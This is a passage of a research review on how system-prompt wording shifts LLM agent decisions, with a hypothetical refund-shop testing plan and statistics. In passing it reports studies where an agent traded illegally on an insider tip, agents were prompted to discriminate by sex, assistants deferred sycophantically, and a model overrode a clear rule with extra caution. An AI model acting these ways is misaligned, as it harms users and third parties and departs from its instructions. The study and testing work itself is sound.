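*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that models connect sentence patterns with subject areas because the two occurred together in training data. Kim, Song and colleagues (2026) report the clearest test with agents in *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*. Their agents search for an object in a simulated house, described in text, and put it somewhere. The researchers paraphrased 226 instructions in 29 ways. Some paraphrases changed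 the verb or the form of the request, and some changed the names of the objects. For example, "Put a book in sidetable" became "put a novel in the end table".

Success rates fell by between 21% and 52% of their original value, and object synonyms did most of the damage. For one agent, a Qwen2.5 7B model further trained on the task by trial and error, the results were:

| | Original object names | Synonyms |
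|---|---|---|
| Before task training | 22.5% | 4.4% |
| After task training | 89.2% | 12.1% |

The agents learned to act on particular words. Training added 67 points with the familiar words and only 8 with the synonyms. Trained 7B models could still interpret the synonyms, picking the right object from a complete list nearly 80% of the time, about as often as before training. But when the target was in view, the trained agents took it more than 90% of the time under its original name and only 20% to 56% of the time under a synonym.

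Some of this hesitation has a more reasonable cause. When an agent looking for a "novel" finds a "book", an object labelled "novel" could still be in a drawer it hasn't opened. Kim and colleagues wrote a small program that accounts for this possibility and replaces the synonym with the label of the object in view once the two are likely enough to match. This raised the trained agent's success with synonyms from 12.1% to 57.6% without changing the model, so the words themselves caused a large part of the failure. The study reworded users' requests rather than system prompts, and it tested no model with more than 24 billion parameters.

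Learned associations are harder to test in other settings, because they can explain almost any result afterwards. Llama traded illegally more often at "Phoenix Asset Management" than at "Meridian Partners", and one could guess that it associates the first name with bold trading. If the rates had been reversed, an equally plausible explanation would have been easy to find. To confirm the guess, researchers would need to predict from the training text which name leads to more illegal trading before they run the agent.

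### Instructions that leave a choice open

A shift can also come from what a prompt leaves out. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) defines underspecification as the omission of essential requirements, which leaves several valid but inconsistent behaviours possible. "Escalate unclear cases" is underspecified because it doesn't define "unclear", so the agent has to use its own default interpretation to decide which cases to escalate.

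When a prompt can be read in several ways, an agent often settles on one reading. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3 to write the same programs repeatedly. One task asks for the largest value in a list that mixes integers, decimals and text. Claude's programs returned the largest number every time, but the task's hidden tests required the largest integer. Such consistent but wrong readings affected over 10% of tasks in MBPP, a set of simple programming problems. The rate rose to over 50% on versions of the tasks that were deliberately ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory.

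The rate was 32% on LiveCodeBench, a harder set of problems, though some of those failures may be bugs that a model makes every time rather than misread instructions. The MBPP result is stronger evidence that gaps contribute to failures, because the researchers introduced the gaps themselves. It also shows why a developer can't detect a gap by checking whether repeated runs agree.

In other cases, unclear wording does make a model's decisions inconsistent. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (David, Mulian and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that controls access to protected resources. Its system prompt includes the line "Reject users that are unauthorized and untrusted." The test user, Trudy, is authorised but untrusted. The line could mean rejecting users who fail both checks or users who fail either, and the intended answer was to reject Trudy. With each of four models, the agent was right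 50% of the time. After the researchers' software added a sentence telling the agent to reject users who failed either check, accuracy rose to between 86% and 99%.

As the log-odds curve shows, a small rewording will rarely change the outcome when the model has a strong default, as with the largest number, but almost any rewording could change it when the model is near 50%, as with Trudy. To overcome a strong default, the developer has to state the missing requirement. Filling gaps in the prompt should therefore reduce sensitivity to wording. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) found that results varied more under minimal prompts that omitted the task or the permitted labels than under prompts with full instructions.

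David and colleagues call underspecification the dominant class of failure in the agents they studied. Their software compares what an agent wrote in successful and failed runs and turns the differences into additional instructions. Across four benchmarks and three budgets, these additions raised scores by 12 points on average. But their classification of failures is weak evidence for the claim. On one benchmark, agents skipped a required check in 68% of failed runs and 55% of successful ones. On another, badly built search queries were more common in successful runs (67%) than in failed ones (47%). Some of the added instructions also contained practical advice, such as ways around broken tools, which can help even when the original prompt was clear.

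### A default that survives a clear rule

If a model used its defaults only to fill gaps in the prompt, a complete rule would stop them from affecting its decisions. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) tested this with poker. Before each move, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to write down its estimated chance of winning the hand, the price of staying in (as a share of the pot), the rule, and its decision. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was lower than the price, raise if it was more than 0.05 higher, and otherwise call (match the current bet).

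In 218 decisions, the model stated the rule correctly, made a reasonable estimate of its chances, and then chose a move that the rule didn't allow. In one hand, it estimated a 42% chance of winning at a price of 16.7%, where the rule requires a raise. It called instead, explaining that the hand had only "marginal strength". In 99.5% of the 218 decisions, the model's move was more cautious than the one the rule required.

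Poor arithmetic would have produced errors in both directions. The game may account for part of the asymmetry, though. When the rule requires a raise, every wrong move is more cautious than the correct one, so the figure depends on how often the rule required a fold. But the estimated chance of winning in these violations was on average 0.19 above the threshold for raising, so they weren't close calls.

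Wang then told the model to apply the rule mechanically and to leave out caveats about hand quality. Misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, a drop of about 0.8 in log-odds. Of the remaining misapplications, 96.4% were still too cautious. The prompt weakened the model's default toward caution but did not remove it, even though the rule left no room for judgment.

The default also depends on the model. DeepSeek-Reasoner misapplied the rule in 3.1% of decisions, compared with 11.3% for Haiku in the main test, and most of DeepSeek-Reasoner's errors came from poor estimates. If the refund agent has a similar default, a clearer escalation rule will help but may leave a smaller error in the same direction. A different model could make a different error with the same wording.

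### How an early misreading spreads through a run

An agent makes many decisions in a run, so even a tiny error rate can add up. If each of 50 steps has a 1% chance of an error, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%$$

Even when an error is rare, a small shift in its probability can matter over many steps. An increase of 0.5 in log-odds raises a 1% error rate to only 1.6%, which a test of single steps could easily miss. Over 50 independent steps, it would raise the chance of at least one error from 39% to 56%.

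The errors caused by a prompt's wording aren't independent. Suppose the agent misreads the escalation line on 1% of claims, and misreads it at every step on those claims. The average error rate per step is 1%, and only 1% of runs contain an error. Rerunning those claims wouldn't help, because the agent would misread the line again. With 50 steps per run, an average error rate of 1% per step can mean that anywhere from 1% to 50% of runs contain an error, depending on how the errors cluster.

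Errors cluster in agents because every step reuses the same system prompt and builds on the text of earlier steps. If the refund agent decides at step 2 that a claim is clear and writes that down, then at step 3 the model receives both the ambiguous instruction and its own note that the claim is clear, so it has less reason to look for a missing receipt. Kim and colleagues' agents showed a similar persistence, often leaving an object they needed while it was in view.

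*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,794 runs by coding agents in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms much later. For *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), researchers read annotated failures and estimated that agents kept repeating earlier mistakes in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on the shopping test WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, the household simulation that Kim and colleagues adapted. These estimates are rough because deciding whether a step was wrong often takes judgement.

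An agent can make an early error and still complete its task. *When to Intervene?* (2026) covers 727 runs that contained errors. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Recovery is easiest when something contradicts the mistake, such as an error message from a tool. An agent that misreads an escalation rule may never get such a message, because the payment tool also works on claims that a human should have checked.

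### When several agents share a bias

Some products pass a case through several agents so that one can catch another's mistakes. This works best when their errors are independent. If two agents each misjudge 10% of cases independently, both will be wrong on 1%. If they run on the same model with the same biased line in their system prompts, both may be wrong on close to 10%.

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, planted such a bias deliberately. Their system predicts which students will fail a mathematics course. An explanation agent summarises patterns in the data, and a prediction agent uses the summary to assess each student. A conventional statistical model also makes a prediction. If the two predictions agree, the system uses the statistical model's result, and if they disagree, a judge agent decides. The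 researchers added a line to an agent's system prompt telling it to favour female students in borderline cases. They measured the resulting bias as

$$(b_f - r_f) + (r_m - b_m)$$

where b is the predicted failure rate without the added line, r is the rate with it, and the subscripts stand for female and male students. They biased each agent separately and then all three together:

| Model | Sum of the three separate effects (points) | Effect of biasing all three (points) |
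|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 18.8 | 36.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.0 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 19.4 | 14.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.4 | 9.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.8 | 8.3 |

With Gemini 3, biasing both the prediction agent and the judge had almost double the sum of their separate effects. The system's design suggests why. A biased prediction agent disagrees with the statistical model more often, and each disagreement sends the case to the judge. An unbiased judge can correct the prediction. If only the judge is biased, it receives few cases it could change. When both are biased, the judge receives more cases and decides them in the same direction as the prediction agent.

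Wu and colleagues conclude that multi-agent systems amplify bias beyond the sum of the individual agents' effects, but only Gemini's result clearly supports that. GPT-5.4's difference is within the margin of error, and the joint effect was smaller than the sum in the other three models. In those three, several biased agents still usually produced more bias than any single one. The added line was also an explicit instruction to discriminate, which is much stronger than a slightly loaded phrase. The study still gives the refund shop a reason not to rely on a reviewing agent to catch errors caused by a line that also appears in the reviewer's own prompt.

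## Are wording effects partly a product of measurement, and do stronger models avoid them?

Some reported effects of wording come from the way researchers scored the answers, especially on multiple-choice tests. Others cancel out when averaged, or reflect a sensible reading of the instructions. But these explanations don't account for the largest shifts in agents' actions. More capable models are less sensitive to wording on some tests but not on others.

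### How scoring can create apparent sensitivity

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from two common scoring methods.

Likelihood scoring compares the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options, such as "A" and "B", and counts the most probable one as the model's answer, without having the model write a reply. If a reworded question makes the model likely to begin its reply with "The correct option is", all the letters have tiny probabilities as the first token, and the most probable letter may not be the one the model would have gone on to write.

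In rigid matching, the model writes an answer, but the software accepts only a fixed pattern. A model that replies with the text of option B instead of the letter B may get no credit. With either method, a rewording can lower the score just by changing the form of the answer.

Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. Four were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the other three were GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers scored the models in the conventional way where they could, and then had a judge model decide whether each written answer meant the same as the correct one.

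On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, Gemma 2's accuracy under likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, and a change of template is unlikely to have reduced such a capable model to guessing. With the judge, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points, and the average correlation between templates in how they ranked the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

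On the mathematics benchmark, where the conventional scoring software already recognises equivalent expressions, the judge made almost no difference to the consistency of the rankings. This is what we'd expect if poor scoring caused the inconsistency on the other tests. The large spreads in early studies of prompt layout may therefore be partly artefacts of scoring.

But a model's average score can stay stable across templates while its answers to individual questions change. Human annotators checked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The answer was right under some templates and wrong under others for 27% of the questions overall, and for 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The models always picked the most probable token, so sampling can't explain these changes, though rounding differences may account for a few. Hua and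 colleagues treat the figures as evidence that templates hardly matter, but the figures are also consistent with a wording-by-task effect, in which gains on some questions offset losses on others.

### Does the argument apply to agents?

Scoring an agent's actions takes less interpretation than scoring a written answer. In the insider-trading scenario, the outcome was whether the agent traded on the tip, so answer matching can't explain why Llama's rate differed by 45 points between two names for the firm.

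Format mistakes also matter more for agents. If a benchmark rejects a correct answer because of its format, it underestimates the model. But if the refund agent writes "I have escalated this claim" without calling the escalation tool, no employee receives the claim. Prompt wording that makes this mistake more common therefore causes real errors.

Researchers who score actions still have to decide what to count. Kozachek and Srivastava, for example, counted runs that produced only an empty file as productive. Such choices can make a wording effect look larger or smaller than it is.

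*Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) shows that wording can affect an agent even when its tools are perfectly reliable. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B a tool for a question about the heavy atoms in a molecule. The model called the tool under four of five wordings and answered correctly each time. When the researchers put the tool's report in the prompt, the model answered correctly under all five. The remaining wording had therefore affected whether the model called the tool, rather than its ability to use the result.

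On the molecule questions, however, the study detected no increase in sensitivity when models used their native tool-calling interface. Sensitivity persisted with that interface when the tools returned only intermediate results.

### Tests that found little or no effect

One null result comes from an edit much like the shop's. *KairosAgent* (2026) rephrased the tool-use policy in a forecasting agent's system prompt without changing the instructions. The agent's accuracy in describing patterns in data changed by +0.17 points for climate, −1.95 for energy and +1.71 for traffic, which are small changes with no consistent direction. However, these results measure the accuracy of the agent's reasoning, so they don't show whether it called its tools more or less often.

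*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports that paraphrasing prompts caused no statistically reliable shift in the average choices of any of the four models tested. The models had to choose what to protect, for example an unframed watercolour or a dog in a waterproof coat, both out in the rain. The researchers paraphrased 262 of these prompts, two judges checked that the meaning and constraints were the same, and each paraphrase was then run four times.

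The evidence from Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, is harder to interpret. Their benchmark tests whether chat assistants misuse stored facts about a user, either by bringing them into unrelated conversations (leakage) or by deferring to the user's beliefs (sycophancy). They tried three general-purpose system prompts, modelled on those of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, on 50 cases of each kind:

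| Model | Leakage with ChatGPT-, Gemini- and Claude-style prompts | Sycophancy with the same three prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 12%, 16%, 8% | 58%, 58%, 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38%, 38%, 50% | 84%, 82%, 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54%, 56%, 62% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 74%, 64%, 64% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 62%, 52%, 62% | 100%, 96%, 100% |

No prompt consistently raised or lowered the failure rates. But with 50 cases, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, so the test could easily miss a shift of ten points. Many of the sycophancy rates were at or near 100%, partly because a case counted as a failure if at least one of three answers failed. If the answers were independent, a prompt that raised each answer's chance of failure from 80% to 90% would raise the reported rate only from 99.2% to 99.9%.

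These prompts also did not reword an instruction about memory. When Pulipaka and colleagues did change that instruction, a prompt to ignore memories by default reduced misuse but also suppressed helpful uses, and a prompt to personalise every response had the opposite effect. The null result therefore applies to the surrounding text, and to chat assistants rather than agents with tools.

### When large effects cancel out

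In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of politeness by starting each question with either "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question". They ran GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, asking each question 100 times with each phrasing.

On one question, GPT-4o's accuracy differed by 61 points between the phrasings, and on another it differed by 63 points in the opposite direction. If the phrasing made no difference and the runs were independent, the largest gap among 198 questions would typically be about 20 points, so noise is unlikely to explain the biggest gaps. These gaps may depend on the temperature, though. It was set to 0, where a small effect of wording can reverse a nearly tied decision in almost every run.

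Across all the questions, these effects mostly cancelled out. The only significant difference was for GPT-4o mini, whose share of questions answered correctly in most runs was 6.6 percentage points higher when it was asked politely. GPT-4o scored 4 points higher on this measure when given the order, but that could be chance. *Mind Your Tone* (2025) found that rude prompts did better on multiple-choice questions, so a developer has little reason to expect politeness to help or hurt in general.

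The pattern that rewording B showed in the invented table may be common. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) tested four open models and attributed 54% of the variability in results on individual examples to the interaction between the phrasing and the example. A single phrasing was rarely the best or worst on every example. Researchers comparing models can often ignore effects that cancel out across examples, but those effects still matter to a shop if the same customers always get the worse decisions.

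### People respond to phrasing too

A new employee told to "escalate only truly unclear cases" would probably infer that the manager wants fewer escalations. An agent that infers the same thing has arguably read the instruction correctly. Some of the shifts that researchers call brittleness may be similarly reasonable responses to the wording.

Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave people and five open models the same labelling tasks, rating how offensive a text is or naming the emotion in it. Each task had a base instruction and nine variants. They compared the answers under each variant with those under the base instruction using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and increases as they differ more.

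The average divergence was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models. Most of the human average is probably noise, so the gap doesn't show that people are more sensitive to wording. The researchers had only ten human answers for each combination of text and instruction, compared with 100 from each model, and two groups of ten people will differ by chance even under the same instruction. A trivial change to a conjunction had no significant effect on people, yet it produced a divergence of 0.31 to 0.32, about the same as their average. The same change produced a divergence of 0.02 to 0.06 in models.

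The divergences varied more between instructions for models (standard deviation 0.14) than for people (0.03), which suggests that some changes affected the models much more than others did. The comparison isn't exact, because noise in the human data may hide smaller effects.

People's answers differed significantly from those under the base instruction in 8 of 18 comparisons, most clearly when the set of labels changed. Adding "Be careful with your answer" affected people in the emotion task but hardly affected the models. This is weak evidence that people and models differ, since about one of 18 comparisons would pass the 5% threshold by chance.

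People also answered differently when the offensiveness labels appeared in reverse order, although the order has nothing to do with how offensive a text is. So people don't always interpret phrasing correctly when they respond to it. The defence works best for directional wording, where the phrase gives a real hint about what the developer wants, but it doesn't explain why an agent would break the law more often at a firm called Phoenix.

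Even where people and models are equally sensitive to wording, the consequences can differ. If a shop has twenty employees, each will read its escalation instruction in their own way and some of their differences will cancel out, whereas a single agent applies the same reading to every claim.

### Do more capable models avoid the problem?

Studies disagree on whether larger models are less sensitive to prompt changes. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that sensitivity fell as models within a series got larger, and that models trained to follow instructions were less sensitive than their base versions. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), which tested questions about images, found no consistent trend with size. The deviation in accuracy across prompt formats was smaller in the 32-billion-parameter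 version of Qwen2.5-VL (2.6 points) than in the 7-billion version (7.1), but larger in the 27-billion version of Gemma 3 (5.9) than in a smaller version (3.9).

Romanou and colleagues compared small open models with two commercial models. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how far accuracy fell from the original to the worst version of each type of change. The average drops, in percentage points, were:

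| Model | Typos and other word-level changes | Extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |

The commercial models were much less sensitive than the small ones to extra characters around the prompt, although part of that difference might come from answer formats that the scoring software didn't recognize. They handled typos hardly any better. Paraphrases, which are closest to a developer's rewording, had almost no effect on average accuracy in most of the models, but they lowered GPT-5's accuracy more than that of any small model. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so this result may understate what it can do. But reasoning helped Claude only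 a little. With the most damaging word-level changes, it reduced the drop in accuracy from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

So greater capability seems to remove some kinds of sensitivity to wording, but not all. Training could reduce it more directly. Sadrieh found that training on several phrasings at once can push a model's weights in conflicting directions. Resolving these conflicts nearly halved the variance on individual examples in fully retrained models, with little loss of accuracy.

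Newer models look very stable on *DelegationBench* (2026), which tests whether agents correctly choose between acting and asking first, as the refund agent must when deciding whether to escalate. When the researchers paraphrased the facts of 192 cases, GPT-5.6 Luna's balanced accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.8%. On the paraphrased cases, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 97.0% and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 98.8%.

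These scores could mean that the models are robust to wording, or that the cases were too easy for wording to matter. If we treat GPT-5.6 Luna's scores as ordinary success rates, its errors doubled from 0.6% to 1.2%, a shift of 0.7 in log-odds. On an evenly balanced decision, the same shift would change the outcome in 17% of runs. The doubling probably reflects only one or two cases, so it may well be noise, but the example shows that we can infer little about harder decisions from a near-perfect score. The same caution applies to the GPT and Claude models that never traded illegally in the insider-trading test.

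### Anthropic's cut to Claude Code's prompt

If newer models need less detailed instructions, a developer may be able to delete badly worded lines instead of fixing them. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company deleted more than four fifths of Claude Code's system prompt for newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, and found "no measurable loss" in its own coding tests.

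Many of the deleted lines were rules that older models had needed. For example, the old prompt instructed the model to write no comments in code by default and to limit any comment to one short line. This prevented many incorrect comments but was wrong for some complex code. The new prompt instructs the model to match the surrounding code, including in how many comments it has. Anthropic also found requests in which the system prompt, other instruction files and the user gave conflicting instructions about documentation. It reports that Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but had to think more carefully to do so.

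*You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) describes a similar reversal, in which a heavily constrained prompt lost its advantage as models became more capable. A prompt instruction that corrected an older model's mistakes can therefore cause mistakes in a newer one.

The cut is good evidence that newer Claude models can code well without most of the old rules, but weaker evidence that they are insensitive to wording. Anthropic gives no scores or error bars, so "no measurable loss" could mean a small loss, or gains on some tasks that offset losses on others. A coding test that checks whether a program works also wouldn't detect a change in the number of comments. Anthropic also kept some of the deleted text, moving instructions on code review into files that the agent loads when it needs them, and instructions on tools into the tools' descriptions.

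### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Sceptics have shown that poor scoring exaggerated sensitivity to wording on some benchmarks, and that rewording often leaves average accuracy almost unchanged. Studies of agents show that irrelevant details can change how often some models take an action by tens of points. These findings are compatible because most of the null results concern averages or decisions that weren't close. Neither set of studies shows whether stronger models respond less to wording or just face fewer close decisions.

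The refund shop could test this on several models from one family, using claims that range from clear to borderline. It would record which tool the agent called, so no answer matching would be needed. It would run each claim many times under the original prompt, several meaning-preserving rewordings and a few directional ones, along with a second set of runs under the original prompt. It would alternate between the prompts so that changes on the provider's servers affected them all equally.

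*JudgeSense* (2026) uses this kind of control for models that score other models' output. Claude Opus 4.7's verdicts on factual accuracy agreed 99.0% of the time when the same prompt was repeated and 96.0% when it was reworded, so repetition alone doesn't explain 3 percentage points of the disagreement.

If apparent wording effects are artefacts of scoring or noise, the rewordings that preserve the prompt's meaning should change the agent's tool calls no more than repeating the original prompt does. The shop could give the same instructions to people who handle refunds to find out which shifts are reasonable readings. If a directional phrase makes both people and agents escalate fewer claims, it probably does suggest escalating less, although the shop would still have to decide whether the new rate is right.

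The shop would test the effect of capability by comparing models on claims that each one escalates about half the time under the original prompt. If stronger models are less sensitive to wording, rewording the prompt should shift their log-odds of escalating these claims less. If the shifts are just as large but fewer claims are borderline, a stronger model will make fewer wording-related errors, but its decisions on borderline claims will still depend on how the developer phrased the rule.

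## How can structured tests find a bias caused by wording?

A developer can find a bias caused by wording by running the same tasks under several wordings that ask for the same thing, and checking whether the agent's actions differ by more than chance allows. For the refund shop, the procedure has eight steps:

1. State what must not change. The agent should escalate the same claims however the shop phrases the escalation rule.
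2. Write several versions of the line.
3. Check that the versions mean the same, and discard any that don't.
4. Run every version on every claim in a test set.
5. Repeat each combination of version and claim.
6. Score what the agent did, using the record of its tool calls.
7. Estimate the effect of each version and its margin of error.
8. Test the version that looks worst on new claims.

### What must not change

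Software testers call the statement in step 1 a metamorphic relation. Metamorphic testing compares a program's outputs for related inputs, so unlike an ordinary test, it doesn't require the right answer, which often nobody knows. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a program that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative. Replacing a word with a synonym shouldn't change the label, so if it does, at least one of the two labels is wrong. In *LLMORPH*, Cho and Ruberto (2026) used 36 such relations to test three language models without human-labelled data.

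Tests of this kind often change the input and leave the instructions alone. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) requires the prompt to stay the same and treats changes to it as a separate topic. To test a system prompt, the shop does the reverse, keeping the claims fixed and changing the instruction. If wordings w and w′ mean the same, the relation for claim t is

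$$P(\text{escalate} \mid w, t) = P(\text{escalate} \mid w', t)$$

Because the relation concerns probabilities, a single mismatch between two runs proves nothing.

Wording meant to shift behavior in one direction needs a weaker relation. The instruction "Escalate only truly unclear cases" should not raise the escalation rate on any claim, and it should change nothing on claims that are obviously unclear. If the agent starts paying claims with contradictory evidence, the edit has violated the relation, even though the shop never decided what the overall escalation rate should be.

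For agents, the relation should cover what the agent did, not how it described its work. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) treats two runs as equivalent if they leave the system in the same state, such as a confirmed flight for the right passenger. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, success fell from 96.9% on the original tasks to 88.1% on the most heavily altered ones. Those versions also contained irrelevant details and corrections partway through, so rephrasing alone may not explain the drop. Another difference is that Gupta altered users' requests, whereas the shop would alter its own instructions.

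### Writing the variants and checking them

Suppose the shop has the original line and five candidates:

- "If a case is unclear, escalate it."
- "Escalate any case that is unclear."
- "Unclear cases are to be escalated."
- the original line as a bullet point
- "Escalation is for unclear cases."

The last wording fails the check. The original requires the agent to escalate unclear cases, but this version could be read as only forbidding the agent to escalate other cases. The shop discards it and keeps five wordings, including the original.

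Paraphrases that change the meaning can make the results impossible to interpret. *Impacts of Prompt Perturbation on Reducing Bias and Hallucination* (Yousefi, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4 to write variations of reasoning questions that were meant to keep the same meaning. On one set of logic puzzles, Claude 3 Opus scored 40.0% on the original questions and 82.3% on the variations. A stable model would have scored about the same on both, yet the paper takes this result as a sign of the model's stability. Some variations may have been easier puzzles.

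Software can catch some of these mistakes. *JudgeSense* automatically checks that both versions of an instruction allow the same answers, that neither inverts the question, and that the two aren't near-duplicates. In the benchmark's first version, one template inverted the question, which inflated the measured disagreement for every model. But these checks can't establish that two instructions require the same judgement. The shop could test that by giving each version to a different group of employees and comparing which claims each group would escalate.

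A test is also weaker when one model writes all the variants, as GPT-4 did for Yousefi and colleagues. Its paraphrases will share habits of style, so five of them provide less information than five from different writers. *JudgeSense* had a similar problem with models from the same vendor. When the researchers stopped counting those models as independent evidence, the standard errors grew by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.6, and two of the four effects no longer clearly exceeded the smallest size they considered meaningful. The shop should collect variants from several employees and at least two models.

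### Running every wording on every claim

The shop picks 40 claims, most of them borderline, and experienced employees agree on the right outcome for each. It runs each of the five wordings 15 times on every claim, alternating between wordings, for 600 runs per wording and 3,000 in total.

Every wording gets the same claims, so none can look better by getting easier ones. The repeats are needed to distinguish a wording's effect on a particular claim from noise. A script then checks whether the agent paid or escalated the claim and counts a failure if the action differs from the agreed outcome. Without agreed outcomes, the shop could run the same tests on escalation rates, but it would learn only that the wordings differ, not which one is better.

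The shop can reduce the cost by replaying part of each run. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that records an agent's run, then replays chosen steps and executes the rest live with the changed code. The shop could replay the order lookup and run only the decision that follows. That would remove noise from the earlier steps, but the test would miss any wording that makes the agent skip the lookup. Chawla and Koul's tests caught the faulty code in all six recorded failures, but they used a simulated model, so the result doesn't show how well replay handles a real model's randomness.

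### How many runs the test needs

If p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates under two wordings, the number of runs needed per wording is about

$$n = (z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2 \, \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here z_α depends on the accepted risk of a false alarm and z_β on the accepted risk of missing a real difference. For a two-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power (the chance of detecting the difference), z_α is 1.96 and z_β is 0.84. Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 10% then takes about 430 runs per wording, while detecting a rise from 5% to 6% takes more than 8,000.

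Each additional comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. A simple correction is to divide the 5% risk by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, z_α becomes 3.02 and the shop needs about 820 runs per wording. With the four comparisons it is planning, it needs about 610, so its 600 are nearly enough.

The formula assumes that runs are independent, as they would be if each used a new claim. Repeating the same 40 claims is less informative if the effect of the wording varies between claims. If that variation has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, it alone gives the average effect a standard error of 10/√40, or about 1.6 points, however many times each claim is repeated. With 430 different claims, this standard error would be about 0.5 points. The shop therefore learns more about future claims by adding new claims to the test than by repeating the same ones.

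A study that is too small can make a wording look harmless. *JudgeSense* reports that in 36 of 87 measurements, the observed effect was smaller than the smallest one that could have been reliably detected. It treats these results as uninformative, not as evidence of no effect. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) builds this distinction into a testing tool for agents, which reports "inconclusive" when there are too few runs for a pass or a fail.

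Bhardwaj also adapts Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose the shop knows that the old wording fails 5% of the time and wants to know if a new one fails 10% of the time. It keeps a running score, adding ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.69 for each failure and ln(0.90/0.95) = −0.05 for each success. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of a miss, it concludes that the new wording is worse if the score reaches ln(0.80/0.05) = 2.77, and that it isn't if the score falls to ln(0.20/0.95) = −1.56. The test would end after four runs if all of them failed, or after 29 if all of them succeeded.

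In Bhardwaj's experiments, this method reduced the number of runs by 78%. Without savings like this, a developer could decide not to test at all, since Bhardwaj estimates that 100 runs on each of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000 for complex agents, at $5 to $15 per run. The experiments used much cheaper tasks, and their 7,605 runs cost $227. The 100 runs are meant to detect a 10-point drop in success, but that number looks low for comparing two measured rates. By the formula above, detecting a rise in failures from 5% to 15% takes about 180 runs per version at the 90% power Bhardwaj assumes.

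### Estimating the effect of each wording

Suppose the shop gets these invented results:

| Wording | Failures in 600 runs | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Escalate unclear cases." (original) | 36 | 6.0% |
| "If a case is unclear, escalate it." | 39 | 6.5% |
| "Escalate any case that is unclear." | 33 | 5.5% |
| "Unclear cases are to be escalated." | 60 | 10.0% |
| The original as a bullet point | 42 | 7.0% |

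A chi-square test checks whether the five rates differ by more than chance would explain. If wording made no difference, each wording would have about 42 failures and 558 successes. For each of the ten counts, the shop squares the difference between the observed and expected numbers and divides by the expected number. The sum of the ten results, χ², is 11.5. Chance alone would produce a value this large about 2% of the time.

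Cramér's V converts χ² into a measure of strength between 0 and 1. For a table with N runs, r rows and c columns of counts, it is

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N \cdot \min(r-1,\, c-1)}} = \sqrt{\frac{11.5}{3000 \cdot 1}} \approx 0.06$$

By the usual conventions that is a very weak association, even though one wording adds four mistakes per hundred claims. V is small here because failures are rare under every wording. V also has no sign, so it can't show which wording is worse. The shop should use the chi-square test to decide whether to look further, and the failure rates to judge how much a difference matters.

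The chi-square test also ignores which claim each run came from. A significant result could mean that the fourth wording is worse in general, or that it is much worse on a few of these 40 claims. A multilevel regression separates the two. It uses the same four parts as the equation for p(w,t), but in log-odds:

$$\ln \frac{p(w,t)}{1 - p(w,t)} = \mu + \alpha_w + \beta_t + \gamma_{wt}$$

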